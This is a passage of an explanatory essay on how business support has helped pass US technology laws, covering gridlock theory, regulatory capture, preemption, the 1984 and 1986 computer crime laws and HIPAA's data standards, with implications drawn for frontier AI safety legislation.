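# When Business Has Backed Technology Regulation in Congress, and What It Means for Frontier AI Safety Law

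## How bills pass a gridlocked Congress and why a company might want one

Congress seldom writes a new statute for a new technology, and agencies and courts usually apply older laws instead. *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies* (Kreps 2024) treats the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a rare exception, because nuclear weapons were so novel that no existing law fit them. Kreps attributes the usual inaction to weak incentives and limited expertise. For two decades Gallup has asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, and technology has not been among the leading answers. Only 7 percent of members of the 115th Congress (2017–2018) reported a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Members still propose many bills. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) cites a tracker that listed more than 150 federal bills on AI in the 118th Congress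 (2023–2024).

Congress has nonetheless passed some binding rules, meaning legal duties with a penalty for breaking them, that had support from companies or the financial sector. They include the computer crime laws of 1984 and 1986, the health data rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 on company accounts, the spam law of 2003 and the stablecoin law of 2025. Whether business support got these laws passed, and whether it could do the same for a safety law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, depends on how bills fail and on what companies stand to gain from them.

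### Where a bill can stop

A bill normally starts in a House or Senate committee, and most go no further because the chair can kill a bill by not scheduling a vote. A bill that leaves committee then competes for floor time, which the majority party's leaders ration.

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, a step called cloture. Forty-one senators can therefore stop a bill that the other 59 support. They no longer have to hold the floor and keep talking. A senator can now simply object, as Mesa (2026) explains in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*. Opponents can filibuster most bills twice, once on the motion to take the bill up and again on the bill itself, and after each successful cloture vote they can still use up to 30 hours of floor time. The other chamber must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it, or two-thirds of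 each chamber must vote to override the veto.

The November 2026 midterms changed the Senate majority but only slightly changed this arithmetic. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, still short of the 60 needed for cloture (Greene, 2026, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*). They could abolish the 60-vote rule with 51 votes, which means they can lose only five of their own. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) counts at least four members of the Democratic caucus who publicly oppose abolition. Even without the filibuster, President Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and 56 senators are 11 short of an override.

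Sponsors can get around some of these points. Budget reconciliation bills, which deal with spending and taxes, can pass the Senate with 51 votes, but their contents are strictly limited, and a rule on how a company must test its products would probably not qualify. Sponsors can also attach a measure to a bill that Congress cannot easily drop, such as a spending bill. In October 2026, Senators Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Republican, proposed letting bipartisan bills pass by simple majority while otherwise keeping the 60-vote threshold. That would help any company-backed bill with supporters in both parties, but the change needs 67 votes.

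All of this favors existing law, because opponents can stop a bill by winning at any one point. It is therefore much easier for a company to stop a rule than to obtain one.

### Krehbiel's model of gridlock

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel based a theory of gridlock on these procedures in *Pivotal Politics* (1998). Gridlock here means that most members want some change to the law, but no single bill can clear every point where opponents can block it. Krehbiel identified the members whose votes decide whether this happens.

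In this model, a rule's strictness is a point on a line from 0 to 100, and each legislator prefers whichever policy is closer to their own ideal point. The median legislator proposes a bill or leaves the law alone. The filibuster pivot, the member whose vote completes the three-fifths majority for cloture, decides whether the bill goes forward. The president then signs or vetoes it, and the member whose vote completes a two-thirds majority decides whether an override succeeds.

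Suppose, for example, that the median senator wants a strictness of 45 and the filibuster pivot, the 41st most lenient senator, wants 20. If the law stands at 30, any stricter bill moves policy further from what the pivot wants, so the pivot and the 40 more lenient senators block it, although a majority wants a stricter law. If the law stands at 10, the pivot will accept anything up to 30, which is as far from 20 as 10 is, so a bill passes at 30. If the law stands at 0, the pivot will accept anything up to 40. If the president wants no rule at all and vetoes the bill, the 34th most lenient senator decides whether the Senate overrides the veto. If that senator wants 5, a law at 10 cannot become stricter either.

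Congress can therefore change extreme laws a lot but moderate ones very little. There seems to be plenty of room for a deal on a new technology that has no rules, because having none looks like an extreme position. There is less room if older statutes already cover much of the technology, as Kreps holds for AI, because current law is then closer to the middle.

Krehbiel's theory also explains some patterns that party conflict alone does not. Stanford Graduate School of Business stresses in its summary of the book that gridlock occurs even when one party controls both Congress and the White House. The bills that do pass usually have large bipartisan majorities.

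Magazinnik's *Introduction to the American Political Process* (2020), an MIT lecture on the book, lists the model's main limitations. It omits parties, interest groups and the majority's control of the agenda, and it allows only one dimension of disagreement. The filibuster half of the theory also explains little about lawmaking before the 1970s, though that is not a serious problem for laws passed since 1984.

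The omissions show where a company could make a difference. A large employer can tell a senator near the pivot that it can live with a rule, which may change what that senator will accept. An industry can stop asking a committee chair to hold a bill. Companies can also bring in a second issue, such as overriding state laws, that gives a member who dislikes the rule a reason to vote for it. None of these helps much if the company's opponents are equally active.

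### Four kinds of company

"Business" is too coarse a word for this subject, since companies often have opposite interests in the same bill. Four positions recur:

- Makers of a technology build and sell it, and most of the duties in a safety rule fall on them. In AI these are the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.
- Companies harmed by a technology suffer when other people misuse it, as a bank does when someone breaks into its computers. A rule against the misuse protects them and may cost them little.
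- Companies that depend on a technology need it to work, and to work the same way everywhere. The AI term is deployer: a company that uses models built by others in its own products or operations.
- Companies that finance or insure a technology bear losses when it fails, and they need reliable information about it beforehand.

One company can hold several of these positions. A bank may use AI models, lend to the companies that build them, and be defrauded by criminals who use them. It also matters whether a company is an incumbent, already established in the market when the rule comes up, or a newcomer.

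### What a company can gain from a rule

The best-known account of why an industry would want regulation is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, wrote that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." An industry might ask the state for money, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products or enforced prices. Stigler expected most industries to prefer control over entry to cash, because any company that enters the market can claim a share of a cash subsidy. US import quotas on oil, for example, cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Stigler estimated that refiners would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive, except that they would have had to share it with newcomers.

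Stigler also tested the idea on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from railroads. Across 48 states, limits on four-wheel trucks were higher where farms had more trucks, where roads were better, and where the average rail haul was longer, so that trucks competed less with trains. These three factors explained about half of the variation. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck serving two or more railroad stations could carry 7,000 pounds, while a truck serving only one could carry 14,000.

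According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson to argue that politicians go along with this because a small group of producers organizes more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little.

The theory does not hold everywhere, and its famous sentence claims too much, as later commentators have complained. Stigler himself allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey, and noted that politics often favors an industry's small firms. Under the oil import program, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent.

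The economist Sam Peltzman has since offered a softer version, which seems to fit modern safety rules better. According to Conversable Economist (2022), he argues that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favor large companies, because small ones find the paperwork and testing harder to afford. The federal requirement that drug makers prove a new drug safe and effective has this effect, as did the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks left the market.

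Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) adds that a law's self-interested backers benefit from allies with a respectable reason to support it, which matters a great deal in Congress. Yandle was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission and had earlier reviewed proposed regulations for the White House's Council on Wage and Price Stability. He was surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and that some were afraid of losing them. The title refers to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Bootleggers support these laws because they sell more when legal sellers are shut, while Baptists support them on moral grounds and supply the public argument. Yandle thought such alliances did best where the public already worried about a problem.

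### Raising rivals' costs, and Kennard's test of it

A company may also back a rule because the rule burdens competitors more than itself, a motive economists call "raising rivals' costs." This can make sense even if the company doesn't want to keep newcomers out, and even if the rule costs it real money.

Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, worked out when the motive should operate and then looked for it in the lobbying over US climate policy. The model has two companies that sell the same product. A rule of strictness *r* adds *r*/*F* to each company's cost per unit, where *F* measures how well prepared the company is. Each company offers campaign contributions to a policymaker, who weighs them against a personal view of the right policy. The companies then compete, and each ends up with a profit of

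(α + *r*γ)² / 9, where γ = 1/*F*(rival) − 2/*F*(own)

and α stands for the size of the market. A stricter rule raises a company's profit only if γ is positive, which requires the company to be more than twice as well prepared as its rival.

When a rule raises costs for both companies in a market of two, the market price rises by one third of their combined added costs. If the rule adds $1 per unit to one company's costs and $2.50 to its rival's, the price rises by about $1.17, so the better-prepared company makes about 17 cents more on each unit. If the rule adds only $1.50 to the rival's costs, the price rises by about 83 cents and both companies lose. A modest cost advantage is therefore not enough to make a company favor regulation, and at most one of the two can gain.

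Kennard studied corporate support for the American Clean Energy and Security Act, a 2009 bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. He began with 8,216 publicly traded US firms and counted a firm as a supporter if it both reported lobbying and publicly backed the bill. To approximate rivals' costs, he used the share of a firm's competitors in areas that relied heavily on coal for electricity and the share in areas with coal reserves. Missing data reduced the regressions to 531 and 2,722 observations.

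On either measure, a firm whose competitors faced costs one standard deviation above the mean was about 70 percent more likely to lobby for the bill. Only about 0.8 percent of firms lobbied in favor, so a 70 percent increase brings the share to roughly 1.4 percent. A firm's own location in a high-cost area made no significant difference, which fits the idea that relative cost is what matters. Kennard calls the estimates "purely correlational," and firms with high-cost rivals may have differed in some other way that made them more likely to support the bill.

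Individual cases make the mechanism more believable. Alcoa, an aluminum producer that ran nearly 70 percent of its smelting on hydroelectric power, campaigned for the 2009 bill. Its competitor Noranda, which depended on coal-fired electricity, lobbied against the bill and threatened to move to Mexico. The utility Xcel Energy at first opposed a renewable energy standard in Colorado. After finding that the standard hurt its older competitors far more than it hurt Xcel, the company joined the campaign for a stricter one in 2007.

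Kennard also finds that easing the burden on high-cost companies, such as by giving them free permits, can in some cases lead to weaker regulation, because it removes the better-prepared company's reason to lobby. As the policymaker's own desire for regulation falls toward zero, so do the supportive company's contributions, while the opponent keeps contributing. Kennard cites the George W. Bush administration, when opponents did nearly all the corporate lobbying on climate policy. If this is right, companies tend to support a rule once lawmakers already want one, and their support may partly result from a bill's good prospects.

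### Many state laws or one federal law

A company can also want a federal rule to avoid a patchwork of differing state laws. States may legislate where Congress has not, and a national company must then follow the law of each state where it operates. Congress can end the patchwork through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Ceiling preemption bars states from going further than the federal rule, while floor preemption sets a federal minimum and lets stricter state laws survive.

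The difference can decide whether a company supports a bill. In an invented example, twelve states have each passed a law on some product, and each law costs a national company $3 million a year to follow. A proposed federal rule would cost $20 million, and a company that meets it also meets any weaker state law.

| Legal position | What the company pays per year | Change from today |
|---|---|---|
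| Twelve state laws, no federal law | 12 × $3 million = $36 million | – |
| Federal rule with ceiling preemption | $20 million | saves $16 million |
| Federal rule with floor preemption, five stricter state laws survive | $20 million + 5 × $3 million = $35 million | saves $1 million |

A ceiling would save the company $16 million a year, which gives it a reason to lobby for the bill. With a floor it would gain little, and if a sixth state law survived, it would pay $38 million and be better off with no federal law. Such a company would therefore probably spend much of its lobbying effort on the preemption clause, perhaps more than on the safety duties.

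This example also suggests when companies will turn to Congress. With only three state laws, the company pays $9 million, so even a federal ceiling would leave it worse off. A $20 million federal rule becomes cheaper only when there are at least seven state laws. State legislatures therefore create much of the demand for federal law.

A federal rule can also give a national company a welcome, though perhaps unintended, advantage over smaller competitors. If the rule costs every company the same $20 million, a small firm that sells in only one regulated state sees its compliance costs rise from $3 million to $20 million.

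The table does not show the effect on the public. A ceiling removes the five stricter state laws along with the seven weaker ones, so people in the five stricter states lose whatever extra protection they had. Whether the trade is good depends on how strong the federal rule is, which the company's savings don't measure.

### Regulatory capture, and what counts as "carried by business"

Critics often call industry-backed regulation "regulatory capture." People routinely credit Stigler's article with the idea, but Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase does not come from the article. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that both goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers.

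Industry support is therefore some evidence that companies influenced a rule, but not evidence that the rule is bad. Companies know things about their products that regulators need to know, and a company that wants a predictable rule or a single national standard may want what the public wants. By Peltzman's argument, a rule can also help incumbents and still be worth having. But business support does not show that a rule is sound either, so judging a rule requires examining its contents.

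Experts also disagree about which kind of capture to fear. Dickinson argues that laws written for a specific technology tend to entrench incumbents, since the largest companies are best placed to shape them, and would rather rely on general law such as liability for harm. Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024, and most interviewees instead feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Most also thought that US policy on general-purpose AI was not captured at the time. The sample was small and left out current employees of the companies that develop such models, so the interviews are better evidence of outside experts' worries than of what companies were doing.

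Evidence that a law entrenched incumbents would include newcomers leaving the market after it passed. To check whether the law was weakened, one could compare its final text with earlier drafts or with the state laws it replaced.

Capture is a question about whether a law is good. Whether business got it passed is a separate question, and in what follows a law counts as carried by business only if it meets three conditions:

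1. Companies sought or accepted binding duties.
2. Their support removed an obstacle, such as a hostile committee or a shortage of votes for cloture.
3. The bill would probably have stalled without that support.

Praise for a bill's aims and voluntary pledges do not meet the requirement about duties. To show that support removed an obstacle, one has to name the obstacle and who was blocking the bill beforehand.

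The hardest thing to show is that a bill would have stalled without business support, because nobody can rerun the vote. The order of events offers some evidence, since companies that joined before a bill had the votes may have helped win some of them, while companies that joined afterwards may only have wanted a say in the details. Other pressures behind the bill, such as a scandal or a shift in public opinion, also need to be considered. A lopsided final vote isn't enough to show that business support mattered, because business may have cleared away the opposition or there may never have been much of it.

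The 2009 climate bill failed even though major companies supported it. An alliance that included BP, Duke Energy, Caterpillar and Alcoa published draft legislation, and in June 2009 the House passed a bill modeled directly on it. These companies were willing to accept binding duties, and many observers thought industry backing was a precondition for success. The bill stalled in the Senate in 2010 as opposition grew among Republican voters.

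## Companies harmed by other people's use of a technology: the computer crime laws of 1984 and 1986

The computer crime laws of 1984 and 1986 met far less resistance than the 2009 climate bill, partly because they demanded almost nothing of companies. They made it a federal crime to break into certain computers, so companies stood to gain as potential victims. It is less clear whether companies also persuaded Congress to act, because witnesses in the early 1980s described businesses that felt little need for a new law and often kept quiet about break-ins.

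### Ribicoff's bill and the doubts about it

Senator Abraham Ribicoff, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a computer crime bill in June 1977. Much of the early concern was about the government's own computers. The GAO, Congress's auditing agency, testified on the bill that about 62 percent of computer crimes against the government involved entering false data (*Federal Computer Systems Protection Act of 1978 (S. 1766)*, 1978). The Senate Judiciary Committee never sent the bill to the floor, according to Taber, an IBM employee who wrote about it in a personal capacity.

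Ribicoff tried again in 1979 with a nearly identical bill. It covered computers belonging to the government, to certain financial institutions and to any entity that affected interstate commerce, which would have included most large companies. Senator Orrin Hatch objected at a hearing that some 40 sections of federal law already applied to computer abuse and that the bill might greatly expand federal power, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Computer Systems Protection Act of 1979, S. 240* (1980). The bill had not become law when Ribicoff left the Senate in January 1981.

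Representative Bill Nelson, who had sponsored Florida's computer crime law in 1978, took up the idea in the House. At a September 1982 hearing on Nelson's bill, Roger Olsen, a deputy assistant attorney general at the Justice Department, said that statistics on computer crime did not exist and that he could not "in all candor" tell Congress that legislation was clearly needed (House Judiciary Committee, *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act*, hearing transcript, 1984).

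Olsen did point to a gap in federal law. In the Seidlitz case, the owner of a computer company dialed into a former employer's system and stole confidential software. Prosecutors used the federal wire fraud law, which applies only to communications that cross state lines. They could bring a federal case only because two of his 50 calls had done so.

The *Federal Computer Legislation Status Report* attributes six years of delay to disputes over wording, factions among lawmakers and lawyers, the Reagan administration's wish to limit the federal bureaucracy, and the lack of hard data. It does not list opposition from companies as a cause.

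### What companies told Congress

The witness closest to the computer industry at the 1982 hearing was Milton Wessel. He had been general counsel for 17 years to the Association of Data Processing Service Organizations, a trade group of about 560 computer service companies, though he stressed that he was not speaking for it. He said computer crime problems came to him "at almost the noise level," and that members generally thought they could handle them with better management and security. Wessel did not rule out a criminal statute, but he had seen no great demand for one, and he warned that such laws can give people who ought to be protecting their own systems an excuse not to.

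This was one lawyer's impression, from a year before hacking became front-page news. The association sent a witness to another House hearing in July 1983, so its interest may have grown.

Companies that had suffered break-ins often did not report them. Floyd Clarke, an FBI official, told the House in 1982 that his agents relied on referrals for these cases and had opened fewer than 100 in a year. In draft testimony from October 1983, in the Reagan Library's *Computer Crime (1 of 2)*, Clarke wrote that some businesses, especially financial ones, were reluctant to report losses because they did not want to look financially insecure. At the July 1983 hearing, published as the House Small Business Committee's *Small Business Computer Crime Prevention Act* (1983), the security researcher Donn Parker said that victims stayed silent out of embarrassment and fear of losing business.

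Companies probably slowed the legislation by not reporting more of their losses. The strongest objection to a federal law was that nobody could show how much computer crime there was, and banks held some of the missing evidence.

Bobby Marrs, whose family ran a small money order company, was an exception. He told the committee that a trusted programmer had stolen money orders for months and used the company's computer to hide the thefts. As Marrs understood it, the authorities considered the embezzlement a civil matter. They prosecuted the programmer for theft only because he later broke into the office and stole some records.

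Banks were more active on the related issue of credit card counterfeiting and misuse. Draft Justice Department testimony in the Reagan Library file describes more than a year of meetings with banks and the card industry. The industry drafted early bills that would have made virtually every credit card crime a federal offense, which the department thought went too far.

A House bill then combined card fraud with a new offense of computer fraud. In November 1983 the department's John Keeney asked Congress to separate the two. He said there was general agreement that a card law was needed, but the department had not yet decided whether it wanted a computer crime law. The banks' clearest request was therefore for the card provisions. Credit bureaus also had a reason to want protection, because earlier that year the FBI had identified an intruder who took credit information on more than 80 people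 and charged goods to their cards.

### The 414s, *WarGames* and the 1984 law

Hacking became a popular subject in the summer of 1983. The film *WarGames*, about a teenager who dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, came out in June, and Representative Ron Wyden cited it at the July hearing. That summer the FBI also tracked down the 414s, a group of young people from Milwaukee named after the city's area code.

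The 414s had broken into a computer at the Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986), they gained access to the radiation treatment records of 6,000 past and present patients and could have altered the doses. The case gave Congress an easily understood example of a danger other than financial loss.

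The evidence on the scale of the problem had hardly changed. Clarke noted in an October 1983 draft no dramatic increase in computer crime and no significant trouble in prosecuting it under existing law. That month the House passed Wyden's bill, which set up a task force to study the problem for small businesses but created no new crime. A subcommittee that had held hearings on hackers concluded in the House Science and Technology Committee's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984) that the greatest threat came from people with authorized access to the computers, and it recommended a national commission.

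The House passed a computer crime bill in July 1984, and in October Congress put parts of it into a large crime package attached to a must-pass stopgap spending bill. IP Mall's *Consolidated Legislative Intellectual Property (CLIP) 1969-1988* lists the computer act as chapter XXI of the package, which also had chapters on trademark counterfeiting, hostage-taking and aircraft sabotage. President Reagan signed it on October 12. Few members probably voted for the package because of chapter XXI, so the final vote is poor evidence that business or anyone else supported a computer crime law.

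The chapter was called the Counterfeit Access Device and Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. An "access device" is a credit card, an account number or something similar, so Congress had kept card fraud and computer crime together, though Keeney wanted to separate them. The banks' interest in card fraud may have helped the computer provisions pass, but it is hard to say how much in such a large package.

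The computer provisions were narrow:

| What an intruder did without authorization | Offense |
|---|---|
| Obtained classified information from a computer | Felony |
| Obtained customers' financial records from a bank, or credit histories from a credit bureau | Misdemeanor |
| Trespassed in a government computer | Misdemeanor |

The 1984 law did not cover most business computers or the hospital computer that the 414s had entered. Its provision on bank records was meant to protect privacy, and it covered only customers who were individuals or partnerships of up to five people. The provision did not create a general offense of stealing a bank's money by computer, which a bank drafting the law for its own benefit would probably have put first.

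### The wider law of 1986

Toensing (1985), speaking for the Justice Department, called the 1984 provision ineffective and urged Congress to pass the administration's bill (*Statement of Victoria Toensing on October 30, 1985 Concerning Computer Crime Legislation*).

Congress also had some data from companies by then. In June 1984 an American Bar Association task force published a survey of about 1,000 private organizations and public agencies, of which 283 replied. The Senate Judiciary Committee cited its findings that more than half of the respondents had been victims of computer crime and that more than a quarter had lost money, with total losses of between $145 million and $730 million over twelve months. If about 72 organizations shared those losses, their average loss was between $2 million and $10 million. Victims may have been more likely to answer, so these figures are weak evidence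 about the average company.

The respondents overwhelmingly supported a federal computer crime law. They also thought that better self-protection by business would do more to prevent computer crime, and that private industry and individual users were mainly responsible for controlling it. The committee strongly agreed. The survey is the best evidence of business support for the law, although its respondents included public agencies, and agreeing with a proposal on a questionnaire takes much less effort than lobbying for it.

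The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 added three crimes: fraud by computer, damage to data, and trafficking in stolen passwords with intent to defraud. Damaging data was a crime if it cost victims at least $1,000 within a year or could affect someone's medical care. The committee cited Sloan-Kettering to explain the medical provision. The fraud and damage offenses applied to computers used by the federal government or financial institutions, and to crimes involving computers in more than one state. The act also extended the privacy protection for bank records to corporate customers.

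The committee rejected calls for a law covering every computer crime and left the rest to the states. *Technology, property, and law* (1991) counts 48 states that passed computer crime laws between 1975 and 1986, 30 of them between 1982 and 1985. Companies lacked the usual reason to ask for a single federal rule to replace this patchwork, because a law-abiding company had nothing to comply with.

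Commercial concerns did influence the details. An intruder who occupies a line into a paid computer service can cost the provider money without damaging anything, so the committee counted lost computer time toward the $1,000 threshold. It also counted network charges, after an intruder's automated calls left one company with the bill. It made clear that providers could still use a "time bomb," a mechanism that shuts off a customer who has not paid. But it rejected a proposal to treat every break-in as theft of computer time, because that would have made even the briefest trespass a felony.

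The bill met almost no resistance. The House passed its version by voice vote in June 1986. The Congressional Record's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (1986) shows that the Senate majority leader, Bob Dole, brought the bill up by unanimous consent, which any one senator could have blocked by objecting. Reagan signed the act that October.

### Who drove the law

In a 1988 article in *Criminology* on the state and federal computer crime laws, the criminologists Richard Hollinger and Lonn Lanza-Kaduce found no organized opposition and no significant involvement by interest groups. The reformers were mostly individual legislators and experts on computer crime. News coverage was crucial because it supplied data on how common computer crime was and helped define how society should respond.

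The hearings mostly fit this account. Ribicoff and Nelson were legislators with a personal interest in the subject, Parker was an expert, and Wyden brought up a film. The ABA survey and the banks' work on card fraud fit it a little less well, and companies may have lobbied in ways that left few traces. But it is hard to name an obstacle that companies removed. The main obstacles were doubts about federal power, the Justice Department's indecision, and a lack of data, which companies made worse by their reluctance to report break-ins. The law also does not meet the earlier test for a law carried by business, because companies accepted no binding duties.

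It is more accurate to say that business allowed the law to pass. That was easy because the law's burdens fell on people who had no lobby. The law did not require a bank to secure its computers, test them or tell anyone about a break-in, and it gave no company an advantage over a rival, so companies had no reason to divide into supporters and opponents.

Congress could have required more of companies. An FBI official, William Bayse, suggested in 1982 that lawmakers consider reporting requirements. Wessel noted that courts were starting to hold companies liable for badly run computer systems, as when a credit bureau had to pay $10,000 for the humiliation and distress its errors had caused. The 1984 House subcommittee wanted government only to encourage companies to adopt voluntary standards and screen their employees. If Congress had made any of these ideas mandatory, businesses would probably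 have followed the legislation more closely, and some would have resisted. Banks that now fear AI-enabled attacks could likewise support harsher penalties for attackers with little burden to themselves, but duties on AI developers would fall on companies able to oppose them.

Companies did accept one restriction on themselves, perhaps without noticing. The ban on unauthorized access has no exception for victims, so a company that breaks into an attacker's computer to recover stolen data may itself commit a crime. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* notes that some lawmakers have proposed to allow such "hacking back."

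### The right to sue, and the Supreme Court's limit

Companies gained more from the law after it passed. In 1994 Congress added a private right of action, which lets people and companies harmed by a violation sue for damages and a court order without waiting for a prosecutor. In 1996 Congress widened the law again (Senate Judiciary Committee, 1996), replacing the limited class of "federal interest" computers with "protected" computers. These included any computer used in interstate commerce, which came to mean practically every computer connected to the internet.

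Congress passed the law with intruders in mind, but companies also used the right to sue against people who were not hackers. Employers sued departing employees, and websites sued competitors that copied their data. In *International Airport Centers v. Citrin* (2006), an employee who had decided to start his own business erased files from a company laptop before returning it. The federal appeals court in Chicago held that his disloyalty had ended his authorization to use the laptop, so his employer could sue.

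Much of the dispute was about the phrase "exceeds authorized access." The 1984 law had covered people who used their access for purposes their authorization did not include. In 1986 Congress replaced this wording with the shorter phrase, which the Senate Judiciary Committee described as a simplification. The committee was aware of the danger of a broad reading, and it kept the phrase out of the offense of trespassing in government computers so that federal employees would not be prosecuted for looking at the wrong file in their own department. But it left the phrase in the offense of obtaining information, an offense that Congress later extended to nearly all computers.

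Critics argued that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act could make it a federal crime for employees to break a workplace computer policy, or for ordinary people to ignore a website's terms of service. In June 2013, after the activist Aaron Swartz died while awaiting trial for downloading academic articles in bulk, members of both chambers introduced bills to clarify the meaning of unauthorized access and reform the penalties, as the Congressional Record's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* index shows. Wyden, who had cited *WarGames* thirty years earlier, sponsored the Senate bill, but neither bill passed.

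The Supreme Court narrowed the law instead. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant caught in an FBI sting had used his valid login to look up a license plate in a police database for money. He had broken department rules, but he was entitled to use the database. The Court held, six to three, that a person exceeds authorized access only by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases, and not by looking at permitted information for a bad reason. An employee who may open the sales folder but not the payroll folder therefore violates the law by opening the payroll folder. Selling what is in the sales folder does not violate it, although other laws may punish the sale.

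The majority warned that the government's reading would have criminalized a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity." It also reasoned that Congress had removed the reference to purpose from the wording in 1986 and that the courts should not put it back. The Court did not decide whether only technical barriers, such as passwords, can make information off limits, or whether a contract or written policy can too.

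In April 2022 the federal appeals court in San Francisco applied *Van Buren* in a dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. It held that collecting data from pages open to everyone probably was not access without authorization. The next month the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research. Private companies can still sue researchers and competitors under the right Congress gave them in 1994.

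## Companies that need a common standard: health data rules under HIPAA

The computer crime laws required almost nothing of companies, but one part of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 required a great deal. Insurers, hospitals and doctors had asked Congress to make them all exchange data in the same way, because none of them could bring about a common system alone. They got their standards, but the act also contained insurance rules that many insurers opposed, and it led to privacy rules on terms they had not wanted.

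### Four hundred claim formats

By the early 1990s, many doctors and hospitals sent insurance claims by computer, a practice called electronic data interchange, but insurers required different data formats. In *Health Insurance Reform* (2000), the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) estimated that about 400 formats were in use. Insurers and hospitals customized even the standard Medicare hospital form. A hospital that billed many insurers needed software for many formats or clerks to fill in paper forms.

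Insurers did not simply agree on one format because each could want a common format and still prefer to wait. Suppose, for illustration, that converting costs an insurer $10 million and saves it $3 million a year if most doctors use the format too. Doctors will not buy new software for one insurer out of fifty, so the first insurer to convert spends $10 million and saves almost nothing. If all fifty must convert by the same date, doctors have a reason to follow, and each insurer recovers its money in less than four years.

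Some of the gains also went to doctors at insurers' expense. Electronic claims arrive sooner, so insurers pay doctors sooner and earn less on the cash they hold. HHS thought that an uneven spread of costs and benefits might have held back a voluntary standard, and wrote that Congress had found the market "deadlocked."

Michael Fitzmaurice, a federal health official, said in Healthcare Innovation's *The Clock is Ticking* that more than 2,500 insurers had no way to settle on one format. He said an industry workgroup, the dentists' association and the national billing committees therefore asked Congress to have the health secretary force the industry to do "something that they couldn't do themselves."

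State governments could not give national companies a common standard. The Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report ESB 6037* (1992) describes a bill for a uniform claim form, which the Senate passed that February, but if every state had passed its own law, companies could have faced fifty different forms. In *The Feasibility of Creating A Universal Health Insurance Claims Form* (1993), Virginia's Bureau of Insurance recommended using the national electronic standard once one existed.

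Companies gain in this way only from rules that make their systems work together. A frontier AI developer's safety tests do not become more useful to it when a rival runs the same tests, so HIPAA's standards are an imperfect precedent for safety duties. They are a closer precedent for a common format for developers to report test results to customers.

### The Workgroup for Electronic Data Interchange

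The Workgroup for Electronic Data Interchange (WEDI), the voluntary task force that went to Congress, began at the government's request. In November 1991 Louis Sullivan, health secretary under President George H. W. Bush, challenged the industry to cut administrative costs. Two insurance executives, Joseph Brophy of Travelers and Bernard Tresnowski of the Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association, led the workgroup.

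Its first members included Aetna, Mutual of Omaha and the main trade group for commercial insurers, the Health Insurance Association of America. HBMA, a trade association for medical billing companies, also lists the national associations of hospitals, doctors, dentists and nurses, the retirees' group AARP, and the federal agency that ran Medicare. These organizations often fought one another over payment, so their agreement on a proposal mattered to members of Congress.

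WEDI's first report, in July 1992, set out how electronic exchange could become routine by 1996. It recommended standard formats for four core financial transactions and a system of unique identifying numbers for everyone in health care. It also asked Congress to pass a federal law on the confidentiality of health data that would override state laws.

The workgroup then expanded its steering committee to 26 national organizations and assigned more than 200 people to 11 advisory groups. Its fall 1993 report estimated that electronic exchange would save more than $42 billion by 2000, after implementation costs. WEDI warned that this might not "translate directly to hard dollar savings" for the country, since a hospital could spend the money it saved on something else.

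A lawyer from the hospitals' association and one from Blue Cross led the advisory group on confidentiality. *The Fair Health Information Practices Act of 1994* (1994), a House Committee on Government Operations hearing record, reprints the paper in which the group set out its reasoning. The group first considered a model law for each state to adopt within three years, but dropped the idea because it did not expect every state to adopt it. It also rejected floor preemption, a federal minimum that states could exceed, because companies would still have faced different rules in different states. It settled on a federal law that would replace all state privacy law except laws on reporting to public health authorities.

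WEDI drafted the bill. In return for a single national rule, its members would have accepted duties to tell patients what information they held, let patients see and correct it, and keep a record of disclosures to outsiders. Patients could have sued over violations, though a company could have defended itself by showing it had followed the regulations. WEDI included the record-keeping requirement although it expected compliance to be costly.

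That was a substantial offer, but WEDI noted that its recommendations were a consensus of the steering committee, not necessarily the policy of any member. Consumer groups also took part. The draft shows what industry representatives could agree to in a working group, which may be more than each company would have accepted in a final bill.

The hearing, in spring 1994, was on a health privacy bill by Representative Gary Condit, a California Democrat. Joel Gimpel of Blue Cross, speaking for WEDI, said the group's main objection was the lack of a sufficient preemption clause, and that health data could not travel under "51 different rules of the road." The hospitals' witness called preemption the most important matter for the bill to address. Donald Lewers of the American Medical Association, whose practice dealt with three states, agreed that it was needed. Condit asked the panel whether uniform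 federal rules would produce any specific savings, and no one offered a figure.

### A ride on the portability bill

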